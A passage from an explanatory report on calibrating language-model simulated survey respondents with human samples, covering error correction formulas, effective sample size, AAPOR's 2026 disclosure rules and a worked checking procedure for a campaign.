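Fine-tuning reduced the error by 32% on the Pew questions and 40% on the others. It also brought the error of Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, down to 0.096 on the Pew questions, well below that of the model ten times its size that had not been fine-tuned. But the fine-tuned models were still about three times as far from the real answers as a second sample of people would have been.

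These are older models, and the gain may be smaller with current ones. In Imam's European test, recent Claude models without such training matched a fine-tuned model. The prompts didn't describe the person asking, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning reduces mirroring.

### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Fine-tuning can leave errors that nobody notices until people answer the same question. The calibration that Hullman and colleagues recommend uses a small human sample to remove them. As a reminder, the formula is

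estimate = human average − λ · (model's average for the people surveyed − model's average for everyone else simulated).

The choice of λ, between 0 and 1, can change the estimate noticeably. Suppose 35% of 200 surveyed rural voters favor the carbon tax, and the model predicts 45% for the same people and 41% for 10,000 other rural voters. With λ = 1, the estimate is 35 − (45 − 41) = 31%. With λ = 0.3, it is 35 − 0.3 × (45 − 41) = 33.8%, which is closer to the survey result of 35%.

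In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on three questions, about Americans' food intake, their standard of living and the Supreme Court. They used GPT-4o mini and three small open-weight models. Without correction, the average error of the four simulation methods ranged from 35% to 86% of the true value. The abstract gives the lower end as 24%, but that figure is for a baseline that used no language model. With 100 human answers and a λ chosen to suit the data, the average errors fell to between 3% and 5%.

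Most of that improvement came from the human answers. The average λ was only 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the question, so the estimates relied mainly on the 100 people. If answers to the standard-of-living question had a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of 100 people's answers, without any model, would have a standard error of 0.12, or about 4% of the true average of 3.16.

The model contributes the gain in precision, which ranged from 1% to 14%. A gain of 14% makes 100 human answers as informative as 114 without the model. With λ = 1, the estimates were less precise than those from human answers alone for every method on every question.

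The gains are small because they depend on how well the model predicts individuals. If ρ is the correlation between predictions and real answers, and the simulated sample is very large, the best possible gain is

1 / (1 − ρ²) − 1.

A correlation of 0.35 adds 14% to the value of the human sample, and a correlation of 0.71 doubles it. The twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, with an average correlation of 0.20, would add about 4%.

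A correction for the whole population can also increase the error for a subgroup. In the food survey, the correction reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction, the error was lowest with 20% used for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. A campaign with few human answers should therefore use most of them for correction.

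### How many people does a simulation replace?

A researcher who has only a model's percentage estimate, with no prediction for each person, can treat it as a small extra sample. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* gives the formula

estimate = (n · x + w · c) / (n + w),

where n is the number of people surveyed, x their result, c the model's estimate and w the number of respondents that the model counts as. The best w is r, the model's worth in respondents. The combined estimate is then worth n + r people.

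Suppose 35% of 100 surveyed rural voters favor the tax, while a model estimates 45%. If the model's estimate is as informative as surveying 25 more voters, the combined estimate is (100 × 35 + 25 × 45) / 125 = 37%. The model increases the effective sample size by 25% here, but would increase it by only 2.5% in a survey of 1,000 voters.

On new polls, r ranged from 7 to 49 for the 16 models. For eleven of them, it ranged from 12 to 33 in a final test on two weekly polls from mid-November 2026, which the researchers had set aside until they had finalized their method. These figures are averages over many questions. On the older surveys, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and the formula doesn't show whether a new question is one of them. The correction with human answers is safer for a single important question because it measures the model's error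 on that question.

Combining more models hardly helps. On the older surveys, all sixteen together were as informative as 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best one alone, because they mostly made the same mistakes. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between two chatbots is weak evidence that either is right.

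Real answers to other questions in the same survey help more. On a weekly poll, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were worth 31 respondents without such answers, 45 when the prompt included ten results, and about 50 when it included half the survey. Interviewing people about the question itself helped even more. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people everything and adding the model's estimates was worth 81 respondents, while asking 100 people half the questions and simulating the rest was worth 72. If a recent poll included the same question, its result is a much better guide than any of the models. Results from earlier weeks of the weekly poll were worth 286 respondents.

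### Professional rules

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) changed its ethics code in June 2026 to cover simulated respondents. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only humans count as participants or respondents. Researchers must identify any AI-generated cases in a study of public opinion, and may not use "poll", "survey" or similar terms for AI-generated data. Petit and Pachot's term "virtual polling platform" would break that rule, but they published it before the change.

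Researchers must also disclose how they generated the responses, what they used AI for and how many human responses they collected. If a sample mixes people and simulated respondents, they must say so when they describe it. These rules apply even if researchers release the results only to a client, such as a campaign that paid a consultant for a simulated poll. AAPOR expects all survey researchers to follow its code, but only its members pledge to do so.

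A month earlier, an AAPOR task force had published a broader assessment, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). The task force rates simulated responses as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. It sees the least danger in using them to test a questionnaire before people receive it, for instance to find a question that sends respondents to the wrong page. It considers filling gaps in human data riskier, especially for groups with few real respondents, and samples with no human data particularly risky.

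The task force also questions how much money simulated respondents would save. Online panels of real people are already fairly cheap, so replacing a few dozen respondents saves little. The savings would be larger for groups that are expensive to reach, but Rothschild and colleagues expect simulations to be least accurate for those groups. Several task force members work for organizations that survey people, including Gallup and Pew, while others work for Microsoft and Meta.

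### A procedure for checking a simulation

*When Synthetic Users Fail* recommends testing simulated respondents against simple alternatives before using them in any decision. The campaign could do this for rural voters' views as follows:

1. Write down the decision that depends on the answer, the exact model and prompts, and the results that would rule the simulation out. Keep a record of every run, so that nobody can choose the most convenient one later.
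2. Choose about 20 questions on related topics, including the new one about the carbon tax. For each, ask the model what percentage of rural voters would give each answer, and separately have it answer in character many times. Judge the two methods separately.
3. Change only the asker. Introduce the same request with "I work for the campaign supporting this tax", "I work for the campaign opposing this tax" and no introduction. Then reword the request around the survey question while quoting the question itself exactly. Use fresh conversations with the chatbot's memory turned off, and repeat each prompt to average out random variation.
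4. Change only the population, from rural to urban voters, with each of the askers. This completes the crossed design.
5. Put the same questions to about 200 real voters from each group. Compare the model's errors with those from using the national result for both groups, if one exists.
6. Apply the limits from the first step without changing them.

The human results contain sampling error, so the campaign should remove it before judging the model. On a question that splits people evenly, a sample of 200 has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the model's answers typically differ from the sample's by 8 points over the 20 questions, the model's own typical error is √(8² − 3.5²) ≈ 7.2 points.

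Here is how the check might turn out, with invented limits and results:

| Check, averaged over the questions | Limit set in advance | Estimates | Answers in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change when only the asker changes | At most 3 points | 2 | 9 |
| Error in the gap between rural and urban voters | At most 8 points | 6 | 30 |
| Typical error after subtracting sampling error | At most 8 points | 7.2 | 19 |
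| Typical error when using the national result | Must be larger than the model's | 9 | 9 |

The campaign could use the estimates for a rough picture of opinion but would have to discard the answers the model gave in character. How much error is acceptable depends on the decision. An error of 8 points may not matter when choosing which topics to study further, but it could reverse a decision about whether to support the tax. The campaign should also check the carbon-tax question on its own, since the average error can be small even when the error on the newest question is large. If the developer updates the model, the campaign has to repeat the check.

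Passing this check wouldn't show that the model can predict how a message changes opinions, and 200 people are far too few to test that. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 40% to 43%, an experiment needs about 4,200 people who see the message and as many who don't. A campaign that can't afford to test every draft this way could use the simulation to narrow forty drafts to five, add one or two that the simulation ranked low in case the ranking was wrong, and spend its money on a randomized test of those six or seven.
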